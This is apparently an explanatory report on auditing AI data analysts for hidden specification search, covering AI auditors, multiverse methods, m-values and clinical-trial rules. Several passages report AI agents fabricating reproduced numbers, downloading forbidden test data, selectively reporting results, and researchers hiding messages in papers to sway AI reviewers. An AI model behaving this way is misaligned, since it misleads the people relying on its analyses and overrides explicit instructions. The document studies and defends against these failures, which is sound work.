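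The auditor's comments mentioned specification search much more often for runs that failed than for runs that passed, even though no dimension scored it. An extra dimension would make specification search part of the verdict. It could give 0 points if the analyst picked the main result from several and reported none of the others, 5 if the report mentions the search but not its results, and 10 if the report includes every specification the analyst ran. The evidence would be the specification count from the code review.

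The auditor also did not consistently catch cases where the analyst misread the direction of its own result, for instance by calling a hypothesis supported when the estimate was in the opposite direction. These errors occurred in fewer than 1% of analyses, and Bertran and colleagues corrected them with a short program that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction. An ordinary program is cheaper and more reliable than a language model for checking rules this exact.

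### Errors planted in a research record

In a more recent experiment, AI auditors found nearly every planted error. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that saves a checkpoint at every step, containing the question, a report on the result and the state of the code. A separate AI auditor can search these checkpoints, rerun analyses and trace a claim to its source.

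In one test, 25 of 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's work on classifying stars were altered to make the results look better. Claims from two other systems, Kosmos and a coding agent that works in a loop, were altered in the same way. An auditor running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to find the altered claims. With DiscoveryAgent's record, it achieved an F1 of 0.965, which corresponds to about two mistakes per 50 claims. It scored lower with the other two systems' records. Without any record, its F1 was 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent's claims, 0.135 for Kosmos's and 0.315 for the coding agent's.

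The misses show that catching an error depends heavily on how a system organises its log. One altered claim about Kosmos's data raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the true value was in another file that the summary pointed to. In the coding agent's report, Queen and colleagues deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion. The evidence was in the log, but scattered across separate experiments.

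That deleted warning resembles a hidden specification search because in both cases the report omits something instead of stating something false. Most of Queen and colleagues' examples are wrong numbers, which an auditor can find by comparing the report with the record. The city's p-value of 0.03 would pass such a comparison. An F1 of 0.965 therefore indicates how well an auditor can detect misreported results, but the auditor may be much worse at detecting selectively reported ones.

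They also tested whether an AI auditor helps people. Eight participants had an hour to find errors in an AI-written paper, some of them planted. Four received the paper and its code, and the other four also received the checkpoints and an AI auditor they could question.

| Average per person | Paper and code | With checkpoints and AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

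The difference is large, but each group had only four people, and the experiment does not separate the benefit of the auditor from that of the checkpoints. Of the 33 problems that the second group reported, 14 matched a planted error. The other 19 may include real errors as well as false alarms. One participant pointed to a figure that contradicted the auditor's claim of a numerical error, and the auditor withdrew the claim.

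The auditor also correctly found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data during a protein project, despite instructions not to. The auditor identified the round in which this happened, so Queen and colleagues could return to an earlier checkpoint, block the download and repeat the later work.

### How the auditor's instructions and information affect its verdict

An auditor relies partly on information from the people who submitted the analysis, and that information can influence the auditor's verdict. Dong and colleagues measured this influence while auditing 36 papers for a machine-learning conference, STAI-X 2026. The papers' authors filled in a checklist that named the script behind each table and figure, the expected output and any limits on reproducing it. An AI agent spent up to 30 minutes on each of 133 results, a second agent checked its findings, and human reviewers decided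 which problems to raise with the authors.

They raised 20 problems in ten papers, and most of the problems were missing code. All ten groups of authors updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed every case, although some results still had not been reproduced. Nobody knew how many faults the papers contained, so the study could not measure how many the audit missed.

For those ten papers, the team then repeated the first audit three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. Of the 39 results, the agent asked for a correction or clarification of this many:

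| | Audit 1 | Audit 2 | Audit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed checklist | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| Blank checklist | 28 | 29 | 27 |

Many of the extra requests were probably unnecessary. The checklist explained, for example, that some data were confidential. But for one paper, the checklist directed the agent to a script that assembled a table from saved results, and all three audits with the checklist stopped there. One audit without the checklist went back to the code that had generated the data and found that a threshold differed from the one in the paper. An auditor of the city's report should therefore search the log before reading the city's explanation, then use the explanation to sort its findings.

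The wording of the instructions given to the auditor also matters. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* with SocSci-Repro-Bench, the benchmark on which Claude Code did so well. Ten of its 221 tasks are impossible because data or code are missing, and the right answer is to report this. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, they gave the agents the published article and told them to explore other defensible approaches and select the results closest to the published ones.

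| Impossible tasks correctly reported as such | Code and data | With the article | With the article and the confirmatory instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 63% | 70% |
| Codex | 100% | 90% | 60% |

When the agents got these tasks wrong, they tended to copy the missing numbers from the article and present them as reproduced. The earlier version attributes the decline to the confirmatory instruction, but for Claude Code the article alone had at least as large an effect. The instruction seems to have mattered for Codex, whose rate fell by a further 30 percentage points. These rates are imprecise because they come from only ten tasks with three runs each.

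The same instruction helped Codex succeed at more of the tasks that were possible. It gave up on 0.5% of all tasks, compared with 17.8% when it had only the code and data. Pressure to get an answer can make an agent persist through technical problems, but an auditor also has to be willing to report that it found no answer. It is safer to have the auditor run the code and save the output before it receives the report, and then have a program compare the output with the reported numbers. The instruction should be to report what the code produces, rather than whether it confirms the report.

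People who want a favourable verdict can also tailor their submissions to influence the auditor. Luo and colleagues mention researchers who hid messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers, a tactic that has proved quite successful. Dong and colleagues cite a test of an AI assistant that assesses authors' checklists. In that test, rewritten explanations earned better assessments even though the papers had not changed. A comment in the AI analyst's script could influence an AI auditor in the same way. The auditor's instructions should tell it to treat everything in the submitted files as evidence and never as a command, and a test should check whether it does.

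### Blind spots that analyst and auditor share

In the study by Bertran and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 audited runs from all four models, including its own. Under neutral instructions, it failed 5% of its own runs and between 19% and 29% of the other models' runs. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or it may have accepted choices that it would have made itself. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, because no independent auditor judged the same runs.

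A mistake that comes from a model's training can appear in both the analysis and the audit, much as separate runs of Claude dropped the same 184 eyes in the study by Wu and colleagues. If the analyst treats a restriction to ages 25 to 54 as obvious, an auditor based on the same model may do the same and never check when the analyst chose it.

A second auditor helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. In the ministry's case with 100 hidden searches, suppose a second auditor with the same error rates examines all 1,000 reports, and the ministry acts only when both raise a flag. If their errors are independent, both flag about 45 of the hidden searches and 66 honest reports, so 41% of the joint flags are right, up from 22% with one auditor. However, the ministry now misses 55 hidden searches instead of 33. If the two auditors always make the same mistakes, the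 results are the same as with one auditor.

Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend auditors from different model families, which should make shared errors less likely. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, including textbooks and published papers, so their errors will not be fully independent. Discussion between auditors may not help. In an experiment that Kuznetsov and colleagues cite, one persuasive agent lowered a group's accuracy and increased its agreement on wrong answers. Each auditor should therefore record its verdict before seeing the others'.

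Tests that do not rely on a model's judgement provide better protection. Rerunning a script with the lottery column shuffled, or counting the regressions logged by a modified regression package, gives the same result whichever AI model starts the test. Kuznetsov and colleagues want AI reviewers to base their verdicts on such checks, but note that a faithful rerun also repeats the original's bugs. The auditor then needs judgement mainly for questions that no program can answer, such as whether a stated reason for dropping a sample is plausible.

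### Testing an auditor on known faults

To interpret a flag, the ministry needs to know its own auditor's recall and false-alarm rate, and measuring these requires reports whose faults it already knows. Planting faults in sound reports, as Luo and colleagues did, makes the correct answers certain, but the edits may leave traces that a real fault would not. For example, if someone adds a search to a script but forgets to change the file sizes in the log, the auditor may detect the edit instead of the search.

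A more natural method would draw on the instructions that Bertran and colleagues wrote. The ministry could give AI analysts data without a real effect, and tell some to report the best result they can find and others to follow a plan. It would then have genuine logs and know which instructions each analyst had received. A person would still need to read the logs, since some analysts may ignore the instruction to search.

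The test set should include specification searches that are hard to spot. For the job-training data, one analyst could loop over all 48 specifications, another could make a series of small edits, and a third could start from an age range that someone else found in a separate session. An auditor given only the third analyst's log should answer that it cannot tell whether a search took place. The honest cases need as much variety, including long robustness checks and corrected errors, because an auditor that has seen only simple honest reports may treat every loop as suspicious.

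Small tests give only a rough estimate of an auditor's false-alarm rate. An auditor that flags 27 of 100 honest reports could have a true false-alarm rate from 19% to 36%. If it flags none of the 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong if only 2% of reports hide a search. Zero false alarms in 300 honest reports would lower the upper limit on the true rate to 1%.

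Whoever writes the auditor's instructions should not adjust them using the test cases. Luo and colleagues developed theirs on a small, separate set of examples, for the same reason researchers keep a holdout. The ministry also has to repeat the test when the provider changes the model, because the old rates may no longer apply.

### What people should check

The auditor flagged 310 of the 1,000 reports, so the ministry's staff have less than a third as many to read. If they read only the flagged reports, they will never discover the 33 hidden searches that the auditor missed, so they also need to read a random sample of the 690 reports it passed. A sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one of the missed searches. If the staff find none in 60, they can be reasonably confident that fewer than 5% of the passed reports contain a hidden search.

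The staff need the logs for this, not just summaries like those in the study by Miao and colleagues. They should also write down their own verdict before reading the auditor's, because a confident explanation can persuade them when they are tired.

A person should read some reports whatever the auditor concludes, including those on which two auditors disagree, those that could decide a large budget, and those the auditor could not fully check. At STAI-X, for example, limits on time or resources kept the agent from fully reproducing 68 of the 133 results. Human reviewers there also corrected the agent. In one case, they withdrew its complaint about missing code after finding the calculation in another file.

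The ministry should draw the random sample only after the reports and logs have arrived, and analysts should be unable to predict which ones it will include. Each missed search that the staff find can then go into the test set for the next version of the auditor.

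## Reporting the full set of specifications

An auditor who finds the search at entry 7 of the city's log knows the report is selective, but not how much the other 47 results weaken its claim. If nearly all of them show a similar gain in pay, the selection did little harm. Otherwise, the headline figure is misleading, even if the analysis behind it is sound.

### The minimum to disclose

A report should state how many specifications the analyst ran and how it chose the one it presents, and it should include a table of the others. Bertran and colleagues also call for disclosure of the prompts. In the city's case, two sentences cover the first part: the AI analyst ran 48 specifications and reported the one with the smallest p-value. The specification in the plan gave p = 0.21. The table could look like this, with invented p-values:

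| Outcome and sample | No covariates | Age, sex | Age, sex, education | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after 6 months, everyone | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Pay after 6 months, ages 25 to 54 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Pay after 6 months, complete records | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Pay after 6 months, without top 1% | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Pay after 12 months, everyone | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
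| Pay after 12 months, ages 25 to 54 | 0.06 | 0.04 | **0.03** | 0.08 |
| Pay after 12 months, complete records | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Pay after 12 months, without top 1% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| First-year pay, everyone | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| First-year pay, ages 25 to 54 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| First-year pay, complete records | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| First-year pay, without top 1% | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

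An accompanying file should give the estimate, confidence interval and number of applicants for each specification. Suppose all 48 estimates are positive, but only two p-values are below 0.05. Both are from specifications that measure pay after twelve months among applicants aged 25 to 54. One of these p-values rises from 0.03 to 0.11 when the sample includes everyone and the covariates stay the same.

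A table of what the analyst ran will be incomplete if the log is incomplete. In a multiverse analysis, someone with the data runs every defensible specification, whether or not the original analyst tried it, and reports the distribution of the results, so gaps in the log don't affect it. If the city had hidden five sessions on a laptop, a multiverse analysis by the tax office would still cover any defensible specification from those sessions.

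### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest way to use the count is the Bonferroni correction. With 48 tests, the threshold is 0.05/48, or about 0.001, and the city's p-value of 0.03 is well above that. The correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are related.

This correction is too strict when the tests overlap heavily. If all 48 tests always gave the same p-value, it would cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1%. With a standard error of $46, an estimate would also have to exceed about $151 a month, instead of $90, to be significant, so the chance of detecting a true gain of $100 would fall from 58% to 13%.

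Because a lottery assigned the places, the tax office can measure how much the specifications overlap. It shuffles the column that records who won, runs all 48 specifications on the shuffled data and notes the smallest p-value. It does this 1,000 times. If the smallest p-value is 0.03 or lower in 110 of the shuffles, the corrected p-value for the city's result is 0.11. A correction that treated the 48 tests as independent would give 0.77, and Bonferroni gives 1, because 48 × 0.03 is more than 1.

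Either correction must cover the right set of tests, and an AI analyst may not count them all. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents sometimes correct their p-values for multiple testing without being asked, but that the corrected p-values are still not valid, because the set of analyses they correct for also depends on the data. Suppose the city's analyst had noticed the wider gap in pay at twelve months, run only the 16 specifications for that outcome, and corrected for 16. That number would be too low, because with other data the analyst would have run the 16 specifications for six months instead.

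Gunsilius and colleagues' own correction uses reruns of the agent instead of a count of tests. They reset the agent and rerun it on subsamples of the data. They also run the code of the reported analysis on each subsample, to see where the result looks as favourable as the original one. The selection multiplier, λ, is the agent's probability of choosing the analysis when it looks that favourable, divided by its overall probability of choosing it. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a p-value that small, given that the agent chose the analysis, is λ × p. If the city's analyst chose its specification in 40% of the favourable subsamples and 10% of all subsamples, λ would be 4 and the corrected p-value would be 4 × 0.03 = 0.12.

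On the immigration data, the model GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it reselected its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. The method assumes that the user chose the prompt independently of the data, so it can't correct for a user who searched the data first and then asked for an analysis of applicants aged 25 to 54.

### The specification curve and its joint test

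A corrected p-value still concerns one result. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes a way to show and test the results of a full set of specifications together. The researcher lists the specifications that are justified, statistically valid and not redundant, plots their estimates in order of size with the corresponding analytic choices shown below, and tests whether the whole set is compatible with no effect. The working paper, *Specification Curve* (2019), applies the method to three published findings, of which one proved robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

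The estimates need a common scale, so the city would divide first-year pay by twelve. To keep the drawing small, this one includes only the 12 specifications that adjust for age, sex and education:

```
Estimate, $ per month     19  20  22  32  34  35  40  58  59  59  61 100

Pay after 6 months         x   x   x               x
Pay after 12 months                                    x   x       x   x
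First-year average                     x   x   x               x

Everyone                       x           x                       x
Ages 25 to 54                                      x           x       x
Complete records           x           x               x
Without top 1%                     x           x           x
```

The reported $100 is well above the other estimates. Estimates are larger for pay after twelve months than for pay after six, and for each outcome the largest comes from ages 25 to 54. A reader would therefore want to know when and why the analyst chose that age group, and can largely ignore whether the analysis used only complete records or everyone.

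Researchers disagree about how to read such a display. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes between an estimate-centric position, which uses the multiverse to draw a conclusion about the effect, and a specification-centric position, which uses it to find the choices that matter. It argues that most scholars favour the specification-centric position but that the usual charts support it poorly.

AI systems can easily misreport a set of specifications. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman describes asking Claude Code to reproduce one of her papers and extend it into a multiverse analysis. Claude Code reported the share of specifications with a significant result, a summary methodologists warn against. The specifications are not random draws from a population, and adding or removing a few changes the share even though the evidence is the same.

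The joint test avoids part of this problem by comparing the city's curve with curves from data without an effect. The tax office can reuse its 1,000 shuffles, which leave the overlap between the 48 analyses in place. R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis* lists three statistics for the comparison. Two are the median effect and the share of specifications that are significant in the predicted direction. The other is Stouffer's Z, which combines all the p-values by adding their Z statistics and dividing by the square root of their number. The results for the city might be:

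| Statistic | City's data | Shuffles at least as extreme (of 1,000) | Joint p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | $36 a month | 230 | 0.23 |
| Significant and positive | 2 of 48 | 70 | 0.07 |
| Stouffer's Z | 7.5 | 200 | 0.20 |

None of the joint tests rejects the hypothesis that the training had no effect. One shuffle in five gives a Z at least as extreme as 7.5, because the 48 tests overlap and a chance effect in one tends to appear in the others too. If the tests were independent, a Z of 7.5 would be practically impossible by chance. The plan should name the joint statistic, because otherwise the analyst can choose among the three after seeing the results.

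A single summary may also have more power to detect a real effect when the effects are similar across specifications, because it needs no correction for multiple comparisons (*E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis*, 2026). However, it does not identify the specifications in which the effect is present. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) describes a method that tests whether the effect exists in at least one specification, then tests each one with a correction for the whole set.

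### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number for how unusual the reported result is among the results that other analysts might have reported. The m-value (short for multiverse value) is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme. Let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from the plausible ones, for example its Z statistic, and let t₀ be the reported result. The two-sided version doubles the smaller tail:

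m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

The formula resembles that of a two-sided p-value, but an m-value describes how the result varies across plausible analyses of the same data, rather than across hypothetical new datasets analyzed the same way. If the reported analysis is a typical draw from the plausible ones, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 5% of such reports would have m below 0.05.

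Unlike a small p-value, which counts in favour of a claim, a small m-value is a warning. A result with a small p-value and a large m-value is significant and typical of what other analysts would find. When both are small, the significance may depend on an unusual analysis. If all 48 specifications count as equally plausible, both values are small for the city's result. Its Z statistic is the highest of the 48, so P(T ≥ t₀) is 1/48 and m is 0.04.

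For most questions nobody has a complete list of plausible analyses. Miao and colleagues therefore sample them with AI agents, in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, it worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote personas with opposing views, like those in the team's belief experiment, and a neutral one.
2. Each persona completed 20 runs of about 100 specifications. The software logged every specification, not just the one the agent chose.
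3. The team removed specifications without a usable estimate or standard error, and an AI reviewer removed those with major methodological errors. Of some 6,000 specifications, 4,392 remained.
4. For each reported claim, the team took the share of these results that were at least as extreme on the same side, and doubled it.

The agent runs cost about $100, and their results can be reused to assess every claim about the same question. Miao and colleagues used them to assess 897 specifications from 42 human teams. An m-value below 0.05 occurred in 13.5% of the specifications, compared with the 5% expected from typical draws, and 1.8% had one below 0.01. Among the human teams' statistically significant results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, 2.4 times the rate among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

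One anti-immigration team's analysis had a Z statistic of −12.2, which would usually count as overwhelming evidence, and an m-value of 0.03. The middle 95% of the agents' Z statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. On the effect scale, that range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis mattered more here than sampling error.

The width of that range also limits what the m-value can detect. Even if a researcher had searched for a strong negative effect and reported a Z of −5, m would still have been above 0.05.

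The m-value also measures only an estimate's rank, not its distance from the other estimates. If all 48 of the city's estimates lay between $98 and $100, the highest would still have an m-value of 0.04, even though choosing it would have barely changed the result. The m-value is therefore best read alongside the specification curve.

### Which analyses count as plausible

Hullman wrote before the m-value appeared, but her objection applies to it. An m-value requires a probability for each analysis, and nature does not supply one. Miao and colleagues accept that the value holds only relative to a stated collection of analyses, which depends on the agents, personas and prompts. The city's 48 results show how much this can matter:

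| How often the sampling agents choose each option | Chance of a result at least as extreme | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| All options equally often | 1/48 | 0.04 |
| Ages 25 to 54 half the time, the rest equally | 1/24 | 0.08 |
| Always pay after twelve months, the rest equally | 1/16 | 0.13 |
| Always pay after twelve months, ages 25 to 54 half the time | 1/8 | 0.25 |

The estimates do not change between the rows. If the agents tend to choose prime working age, as the analyst does, the reported result looks ordinary. Fixing the estimand removes much of this freedom, because the 48 specifications answer 12 different questions and an extreme result may answer a different question from the others.

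Miao and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the agent by rebuilding the collection with Codex and GPT-5.4. The two sets of m-values ranked the human results very similarly (a correlation of 0.93) and agreed on 93% of the classifications at the 0.05 threshold. This is good evidence that the choice of model was not decisive, but weaker evidence about the range of analyses, because both agents were prompted to vary the same seven kinds of choice.

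Agents may also overlook analyses that people would consider. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents ten years of stock-market data and six hypotheses that human finance researchers had already tested. The agents disagreed for the same kinds of reasons as the humans but explored a narrower range of choices. If agents overlook a reasonable approach, a human who uses it can receive a small m-value without having selected among results.

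Such cases may explain part of the 13.5%. About 20% of the human specifications in the immigration study used a type of model that no agent had produced. If just under half of those were extreme and the other 80% were typical, the total would be 13.5% without any selective reporting. The 897 specifications also come from only 42 teams, so a few teams with many unusual models could greatly affect the total.

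The sampling agents, however, held opposing beliefs and saw their earlier results as they searched, so they probably produced more extreme analyses than neutral analysts would. This makes m-values larger and the warning less sensitive.

### Recovering the choices from many runs

A reviewer has to know which choices agents made to see what they treat as plausible, and a list of choices drawn up in advance will miss some. When Bertran and colleagues sorted the decisions in one set of runs into fixed categories, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) builds the list from the code instead.

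Their software uses a language model to mark every line of a script that makes an analytic decision and to link it to the sentence in the report that describes it, if there is one. It merges decisions that do the same thing under different names into one option, then groups rival options into a fork. Two options are rivals if a competent analyst could not do both in the same script. For the city, "ages 25 to 54" and "everyone" would be rivals, while "ages 25 to 54" and "adjust for education" would belong to different forks. A person settles the doubtful cases.

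Balaji and colleagues applied it to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses of the football data and 19 human ones:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Analyses | 223 |
| Decisions found in the code | 3,946 |
| Distinct options | 777 |
| Forks | 317 |
| Pivotal forks | 17 |

A fork counts as pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and its effective number of options exceeds 1.5. This number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of analyses choosing each option. An even split between two options gives 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives about 1.2. Among the forks that Balaji and colleagues examined, the method for standard errors had the strongest association with whether an analysis supported the hypothesis. Nobody assigned the choices at random, so this does not prove that the method caused the difference.

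Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the accompanying text. The software also lets reviewers judge a single option wherever it occurs. For example, a reviewer who rejects one way of handling missing data can find every analysis that uses it without reading all 223 or failing those analyses as a whole.

The process identifies common forks more reliably than it counts the total. When Balaji and colleagues repeated it from scratch, they again found all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached. But grouping the same input repeatedly gave between 281 and 317 forks. The rate of undocumented decisions is also uncertain, since it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model read the scripts. The work cost $804. The process cannot recover an option that no analyst used, and nobody has yet tested whether it helps reviewers.

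### Padding and weak specifications

An analyst who knows that the report will include a multiverse can manipulate which specifications go into it. The city could add 20 more age ranges close to 25 to 54, all for pay after twelve months with the same covariates. If half of them gave a result at least as strong as the reported one, 11 of 68 specifications would now be that extreme, and m would rise from 0.04 to 0.32. Someone who wanted to discredit the training could instead add dozens of analyses of pay in the first week, before the training could have had any effect. Bertran and colleagues describe this selective construction as an unsolved problem with the method.

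Simonsohn and colleagues' rule against redundant specifications excludes the 20 age ranges, but whoever applies the rule must not know the results. In Gao and Xiao's system, one agent lists the possible choices for a published paper. Another rates the validity of each option and decides how to calculate statistical significance before any estimate exists. A different agent then runs the remaining specifications, and another checks its work. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes similar rules for 324 papers. The agents that rebuild and review the data may not relate any outcome to the treatment, and no agent may read a critique or replication of the paper it analyses.

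The validity check also answers the objection that a multiverse treats good and bad analyses alike. For example, an analysis restricted to people with jobs would bias the city's estimate, so it should be excluded. Balaji and colleagues cite Del Giudice and Gangestad's warning that a multiverse without such curation can become a "black hole". Gao and Xiao's agents assessed ten papers from a leading management journal and rated the paper's own main choice invalid in three of them.

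The published result mostly kept its direction across valid specifications, but often lost its significance. In one paper, 95% of the specifications had the published sign and only 3% were also significant. The agents traced the low share of significant results mainly to one decision, the level at which the paper grouped observations to calculate standard errors. A reader who accepts the original grouping can reject the 3% figure, so the report should name the decisive choice next to the percentage. An AI agent also rated the specifications' validity, so an expert in the field should check at least the ratings that decide the outcome.

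Even in a well-chosen multiverse, some specifications may deserve more weight than others. The city's plan named one of the 48 before anyone saw the results, and that specification's p-value of 0.21 remains the answer to the planned question. The other 47 show how much the answer depends on the choice of specification.

### What readers do with the alternatives

Disclosure would achieve little if readers ignored the alternative analyses or found them too confusing to use. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. Each participant considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win a fight. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest estimate. For the other they saw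 either three or nine analyses arranged as a specification curve. They stated their beliefs about each question before and after seeing the analyses.

The main measure was the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's belief divided by the distance from their initial belief to the displayed result. If someone expects no gain in pay, reads that the gain is $100 and then believes it is $70, the weight is 0.7. Participants gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight when they saw alternatives (uncertainty interval 0.15 to 0.41). Their final beliefs were also probably closer to the median of all the analyses. They became hardly any less certain, although the range of results might have given them reason to.

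Participants spent over two minutes longer on the display with alternative analyses and rated the task as more demanding, by 0.67 points on a nine-point scale. Two-thirds still preferred that display. Of the 48 people who had seen only one analysis, only six named a specific covariate or model when asked what they would try next.

Showing nine analyses instead of three added little benefit, though the groups were too small to measure the difference well. All of the single analyses in the study had extreme results, so the study does not show how much alternatives help when the reported result is typical. The researchers disclosed that they departed from their preregistered plan by removing some outlying answers.

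The three analyses gave the lowest, median and highest results. The city could show its own lowest, median and highest results on the first page of its report, followed by the table of all 48. It should also mark the planned specification, because readers, like analysts, can pick the result they prefer. One participant in the study, shown several results, settled on the analysis that best matched their own beliefs.

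## What journals and regulators require

The city in the job-training example could leave 47 results out of its report because nobody required it to disclose them. Much more detailed rules would apply if the training were a new drug and the city its sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial). Regulators wrote most of these rules with human statisticians in mind.

### The analysis plan in clinical trials

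The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common guidelines for drug regulators. Its *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (E9) recommends that the sponsor of a blinded trial finalise the analysis plan before breaking the blind, that is, before the statisticians learn who received the drug, and keep formal records of both dates. Under E9, only analyses planned in the trial's protocol or its amendments count as confirmatory.

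Under this rule, the city could not present its p-value of 0.03 as confirmatory, because its plan covered applicants of all ages and adjusted for previous earnings. A regulator could reject the claim by comparing the report with the plan, without knowing that the AI analyst had run 48 specifications. The plan protects a trial's main conclusion even without a log.

Before breaking the blind, statisticians may examine the data without seeing the treatment assignments and update the analysis plan. This blind review serves the same purpose as the shuffled pay file, in which an AI analyst could discover the late payroll.

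E9 also includes some specification disclosure. If the plan has no rule for extreme values, the sponsor should run one analysis with the actual values and at least one other that removes or reduces the influence of the extreme ones, then discuss the difference in results. If someone makes an unplanned comparison of the treatment groups partway through a trial, the final report should explain why it was necessary, how far it broke the blind and how much bias it may have caused. The same requirement would apply if an AI analyst compared the groups during a routine data check.

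According to EUPATI's *Statistical Analysis Plan*, a guide for patients, the sponsor submits the plan to regulators and attaches it to the final study report, and auditors check whether the statisticians followed it. Legal requirements for the plan vary. In the UK, *Statistical Data Analysis* advises researchers to finalise it before unblinding but notes that the amended Clinical Trials Regulations contain no specific new requirements for statistics.

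The date of unblinding is weaker evidence in an open-label trial, where doctors and patients know who received which treatment. Anyone who sees the outcomes as they arrive may be able to compare the groups long before the official analysis.

### Records and audit trails

ICH's good clinical practice guideline, E6(R3), covers the programming itself. Its main parts took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released its final version that September, according to *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (Galio, 2026).

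In the guideline's section on statistical programming, ICH expects the sponsor to make every data transformation traceable and to define in advance which participants an analysis may exclude. The sponsor should deviate from the analysis plan after unblinding only in exceptional circumstances, and should report any such deviations in the trial report. It should also keep the programming records behind the outputs in its reports, with time stamps and protection against changes.

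For the city, that last duty would cover the final script and the command at entry 11 of the log, which produced the reported estimate, but probably not the search at entry 7. The section does not mention analyses that a sponsor ran but left out, so even this detailed guideline does not clearly require the part of an execution log that reveals selection.

US law on audit trails is stricter in form. Part 11 of the FDA's regulations (eCFR, *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*) requires companies to use secure, computer-generated audit trails that independently record when an operator creates, modifies or deletes an electronic record. Changes must not hide earlier information. Companies must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself and let the FDA inspect and copy it.

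If an AI analyst altered the pay of ten applicants, such an audit trail would contain ten entries. But a regression only reads the data, so a script that fits 48 models, prints one p-value and saves nothing arguably does not create, modify or delete any record. The trail could then be complete and contain no sign of the 48 models. Under E6(R3), systems should also log user access and workflow actions for the more important data.

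Several details of E6(R3) would suit an AI analyst's log. ICH advises against giving the sponsor exclusive control of the data-capture system, because the sponsor could then make undetected changes. The city would deposit its log's fingerprints with the tax office for the same reason. A sponsor may edit an audit trail only in rare cases, such as to remove personal information included by accident, and must log the edit and the reason. The city could apply this rule when an AI analyst prints rows of the pay file into its log.

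The sponsor should also document who learned the treatment assignments, when and why. For an AI analyst, the record would have to identify the session, because one session can have the assignments in its context while another does not. Access controls should link each action to an individual, so the AI analyst needs its own login and a named person responsible for it.

### Independent double programming

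E6(R3) calls for documented quality control of statistical programming, but its section on programming does not prescribe a method. One established method is independent double programming, in which a second programmer writes the analysis from the plan without seeing the first program, and the two compare their results. In the city's case, the comparison would show whether one program had dropped the 90 applicants with no record of previous earnings.

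AI systems make a second program easy to produce, but a person or a different model should write it, since runs of the same model can make the same error. The second programmer also has to work from the analysis plan, because a program written from the city's report would only reproduce the selected result.

Applied to the job-training data, the three controls would have these effects:

| What the AI analyst does | Plan dated before unblinding | Audit trail of data changes | Double programming from the plan |
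|---|---|---|---|
| Reports ages 25 to 54 instead of everyone | Exposes it | Misses it | Exposes it |
| Drops 90 applicants with a blank field | Exposes it if someone checks the number of applicants | Misses it | Exposes it |
| Changes pay figures in the data file | Misses it | Exposes it | Misses it if both programs read the changed file |
| Compares winners and losers before the plan is final | Misses it | Exposes it only if the system also logs access | Misses it |
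| Runs 48 specifications and presents the best as exploratory | Misses the search, but rules out a confirmatory claim | Misses it | Misses it |

The last row matters most outside the main analysis, because trial reports also contain exploratory results, which an AI analyst can search for without breaking the analysis plan.

### What the FDA and EMA have stated about AI

The FDA's main document on AI-generated evidence is *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It is a draft marked as not for implementation, and it would not be binding even if finalized. In FDA guidance, "should" means a recommendation unless the text cites a law or regulation. This is also true of the FDA's version of E6(R3), but the audit-trail rule in Part 11 is binding.

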